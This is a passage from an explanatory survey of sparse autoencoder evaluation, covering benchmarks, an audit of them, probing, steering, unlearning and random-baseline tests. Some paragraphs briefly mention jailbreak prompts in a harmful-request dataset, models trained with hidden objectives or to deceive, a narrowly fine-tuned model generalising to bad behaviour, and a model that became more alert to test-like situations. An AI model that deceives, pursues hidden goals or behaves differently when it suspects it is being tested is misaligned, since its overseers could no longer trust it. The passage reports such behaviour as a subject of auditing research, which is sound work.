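SCR starts with a deliberately biased linear probe. In one case, the probe is trained to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so it picks up on gender as well as profession. The test then sets the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measures the probe's accuracy on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. The score is the resulting gain in accuracy divided by the gap between the biased probe and one trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and the probe trained directly on profession would reach 90%, the score is 0.5.

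TPP uses a separate probe for each of several categories, such as accountants, architects and dentists. It sets the latents that matter most for one category to zero, then measures how much more accuracy that category's probe loses than the others do on average. If the accountant probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2, the result is 0.18.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They compared seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, and P-annealing, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.

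Their main finding was that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on other measures. Among the widest SAEs for Gemma, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss and Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of seven. Yet in the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs were best or nearly best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. On absorption and SCR, they beat the other designs by 30–40%. Most of the other designs were meant to improve reconstruction, and they differed little from one another on many of the measures.

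Widening the SAEs involved a similar trade-off. In every design, wider SAEs recovered more loss and had latents that were easier to interpret. But absorption got worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also did worse on SCR, although Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that feature splitting was making concepts harder to isolate.

The Matryoshka advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia 160M at all. In the trial version of the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues had found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in newer designs, but after they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs showed the most absorption. They attributed the original result to the many latents in the older SAEs that never fired. A comparison between designs could therefore depend on how well each one was trained. Simpler methods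 also beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, but the researchers kept those tasks to cover a diverse range of criteria.

### Testing the benchmark

A benchmark is useful only if its scores track quality. David Chanin, who had worked on both absorption and SAEBench, checked this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026). The audit covered sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, and sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing. It left out absorption, because that measure diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning, because it needs a chat model.

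One test scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For sae-probes, the scores varied by about 0.2% of their average. For TPP with 50 latents removed, they varied by 23%. The average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have had to differ by at least 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them reliably.

Chanin also tracked SAEs' scores during training, when a good measure should rise. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. With only ten removed, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs, both BatchTopK.

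The third test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on them and checked whether each measure ranked the SAEs by how well they had recovered those features. With ten latents removed, TPP's correlation with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones was almost zero (−0.03). SCR did better at that setting (0.65), but it scored a perfect SAE, built by hand from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP.

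Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87, although its scores clustered near the top. For single features, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy with 16 latents, even though some had recovered the features much better than others. This test has a right answer only because it assumes a fixed list of true features, and Leask and colleagues had questioned whether a real language model has such a list.

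Chanin judged sae-probes the most reliable measure. It uses 113 datasets, against five in the original version, and sets each probe's regularization strength by cross-validation. But it also separated similar SAEs poorly. Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other scores, including SCR with ten latents removed and TPP with 20, a different variant scored best for each seed. Small differences on SAEBench are therefore weak grounds for preferring one SAE to another, especially from a single run.

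Large differences between designs are more trustworthy, since the measures broadly agreed when the SAEs were very different. But the audit weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs. They did best on five measures, including SCR and TPP, and SCR supplied one of their two largest margins. Karvonen and colleagues had focused on removing 20 latents, where SCR may work better than at 500, but SCR gave a perfect SAE a low score when only ten were removed. Of the other three measures, sparse probing had shown little difference between designs. RAVEL gave steady overall scores across reruns but could not be tested on artificial activations. The strongest remaining evidence is the large reduction in absorption, the fault that Bussmann and colleagues had designed Matryoshka SAEs to avoid.

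## Late 2024 to 2026: tests against simpler methods and DeepMind's decision

SAEBench mostly measures properties that researchers expect a good SAE to have. From late 2024, several groups instead tested whether SAEs could do useful tasks better than existing methods.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They trained the ordinary classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the SAE classifiers on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a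 random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

With so many SAEs and datasets, some SAE probes will outperform other methods by luck. The researchers therefore simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data and then uses it on test data. They ran the simulation first with five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and then with SAE probes added. When data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

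That did not surprise them, because they expected SAEs to help mainly when the data was poor. They tried four difficult conditions:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- unbalanced classes, with positives making up anywhere from 5% to 95% of examples
- wrong labels, on up to half of the training examples
- test text of a different kind from the training text (eight datasets)

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results in the first two conditions, no matter how severe those conditions were. In the other two, validation data does not represent test data well, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

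In one of the eight datasets, the task was to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to detect living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all. For three datasets, the researchers also removed latents that a language model had classified as irrelevant or misleading. This improved performance on two of them, but made up for only a small part of the drop, so the main problem seemed to be that even the relevant latents did not generalize to new kinds of text.

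Some early results did favour SAEs. In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues had been reading only the last token, where SAE probes won on just 2.2% of datasets. When they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token, so the researchers trained one that could also read the whole prompt:

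$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here x_t is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines each token's weight, and v determines what the probe detects at that token. Adding this probe to the baselines lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

The researchers got a similar result when they looked for errors in datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression exposed the same errors, but on the mislabelled sentences the latent agreed with the corrected labels more often. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they had been "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that these results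 disappeared once they found strong baselines.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs could help detect when a user wants help with something harmful, a task that matters for safety. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

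They expected sparse probes to generalize better than ordinary ones. They assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have a latent or a small group of latents for each. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to rely on those concepts. An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in the activation, so it can more easily learn patterns that hold only in the training data.

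The team used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the version of the model trained to follow instructions. The 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful-looking text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different innocuous tasks. The labels depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused.

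The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the OOD test. Single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the OOD test, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe partly because they were not trained on the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap, and training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked about equally well.

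The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompts, their AUROC was only about 0.002 lower than that of probes trained on the original activations. On the OOD test, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with fine-tuned ones. These probes could use every latent, so limiting a probe to a few latents cannot explain the loss. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

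Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations for the weak sparse probes and guessed that more than one applied:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them.
- The SAEs may have represented accidental patterns just as well as the relevant concepts, so that a sparse probe had no reason to prefer the latter.

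Better training might fix badly learned or missing concepts, but the first explanation, if correct, would be a more basic problem for anyone hoping to find harmful intent with a few latents.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. This led the team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions, and it removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. The team thought it could have found the flaws without SAEs given more time, as Kantamneni and colleagues had done with the flaws in their own data.

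### Steering and unlearning

Two other studies tested whether SAEs could change a model's behaviour. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) studied steering, which means altering a model's activations to change what it writes. For each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the existing labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

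In steering, SAEs scored 0.165 on average, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. A vector made by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it scored 0.239. SAEs were also worse than this vector at detecting concepts, with an AUROC of 0.695 against 0.942. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the AUROC for SAEs rose to 0.917, so much of the detection problem came from misleading labels on the latents. Choosing latents this way did not improve the steering score, which was 0.157.

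Later results were better for SAEs. With supervised selection and labelling of latents, SAE steering came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but SAEs lose some of their appeal if they need labelled data. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) used only the most relevant latent and weakened its effect from token to token. This beat the subtraction method on mathematical reasoning and matched it on following instructions.

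Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Setting a relevant latent to zero had no effect, so they set it to a negative value whenever it fired. Changing one latent this way could remove the answers to some questions with few side effects. Removing more knowledge required changing several latents, which harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than an existing fine-tuning method did, but harmed the prediction of ordinary text less. *Don't Forget It!* (2025) later reported that a modified version of the SAE technique preserved harmless knowledge better than both the original version and the fine-tuning method.

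### What DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but said those results alone did not justify changing course. They also cited the results on other forms of probing, steering and unlearning, and known defects such as absorption. Team member Neel Nanda added, in an online exchange with interpretability researcher Sam Marks, that the few successes seemed contrived or concerned only discovery. Nanda argued that good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

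These findings were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post with them, had worked on the unlearning study. But Wu and colleagues were a separate group, mostly at Stanford, and reported one of the largest gaps between SAEs and simpler methods.

The team decided to make fundamental research on understanding and improving SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said it might return to the research if it found a promising direction or if others made significant progress on the main problems. It planned to compare related models, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

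The post said that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs and that they were unlikely to transform interpretability any time soon, but it did not call them useless or advise everyone to stop working on them. It advised SAE researchers to concentrate on finding and fixing specific faults, citing Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example, and to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity.

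### Finding what nobody has labelled

Marks questioned whether sparse probing tests SAEs at all. The experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that could be false even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into understandable concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues had acknowledged much the same limitation. Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so there is less practical reason to use SAEs if linear probes can find it and SAEs cannot. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse performance, but thought the gap was large enough to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

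Given this objection, the sparse probes' poor results are weaker evidence that the latents are poor. But the objection does not explain why probes on the full reconstructions also did worse on the out-of-distribution test. That result is more direct evidence that the SAEs lost useful information.

Marks also disputed how much precision interpretability needs, arguing that if interpretability will ever be useful, rough understanding should be useful already. People who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of features had good reason to be disappointed, but Marks had been treating SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with some connection to the model's internal workings.

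One of Marks's examples was a profession classifier that relies partly on gender, like the one in SAEBench's SCR test. Once researchers know about this bias, they can remove gender-related latents without collecting labelled examples that separate gender from profession, which a linear probe for gender would need. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the result less impressive, but still thought interpretability could help where suitable data is hard to collect. A commenter doubted that this would often happen in practice, since people could put the same effort into collecting the data.

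*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes between acting on known concepts, as in probing and steering, and discovering unknown ones, such as a pattern in medical data that predicts patients' health or an unexpected source of bias in a model. The paper argues that the negative results concern known concepts and that successful uses of SAEs mostly involve discovery. Tom McGrath made a related point in the exchange with Nanda and Marks, arguing that learning without labels is the only way to learn something new.

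The use of SAEs for discovery still needs to be compared with simpler methods. Marks had helped run an exercise in which teams investigated a language model trained to have a hidden objective. SAEs were useful there, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. DeepMind's team listed model auditing as a promising use for SAEs. Nanda agreed that most of the best applications were in discovery, but was unsure whether this justified making SAEs the central focus of the field.

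AI companies continued to use SAEs in this exploratory way. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used one to study why training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly in general, and found a "toxic persona" latent that helped control the effect. Later that year, Anthropic used SAEs to assess Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and found that latents related to fake or suspicious situations had become more active during training. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. That month, its interpretability team described its wider approach as "pragmatic", meaning that it would start from concrete problems, measure progress on them and try simple methods first.

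### Comparisons with random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores show that SAEs can be trusted for discovery. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, and the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

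When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the BatchTopK SAE recovered three out of 3,200. The failure therefore depends heavily on the SAE's design and the data. Korznikov and colleagues did not think TopK's advantage carried over to real language models, where TopK did no better against the random baselines they tried next.

For these baselines, they trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some parts random. In one version, the decoder directions were random and fixed, so only the encoder and the biases could learn. In another, the encoder directions were random and fixed instead. A "soft-frozen" version allowed each decoder direction to move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were:

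| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy of one-latent probes | Score for changing one fact without affecting others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the baselines matched trained SAEs and that the standard scores could not show whether an SAE had learned meaningful features. They argued that with tens of thousands of latents, some will track a given concept by chance.

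No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every measure, so "matched" is too strong. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on changing facts.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore move the direction much closer to that feature. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits the similarity with such a feature to about 0.31, the variance explained fell to 0.69. The probing and fact-changing scores fell much less, to 0.64 and 0.68, so those two scores are weak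 evidence that an SAE's directions match the model's features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights received interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on ordinary models. A latent can therefore have a clear explanation without reflecting anything the language model has learned.

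Korznikov and colleagues described their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They proposed that designers of new SAEs use the random baselines as a minimum check, since beating them by a wide margin would be stronger evidence that an SAE had learned real features.
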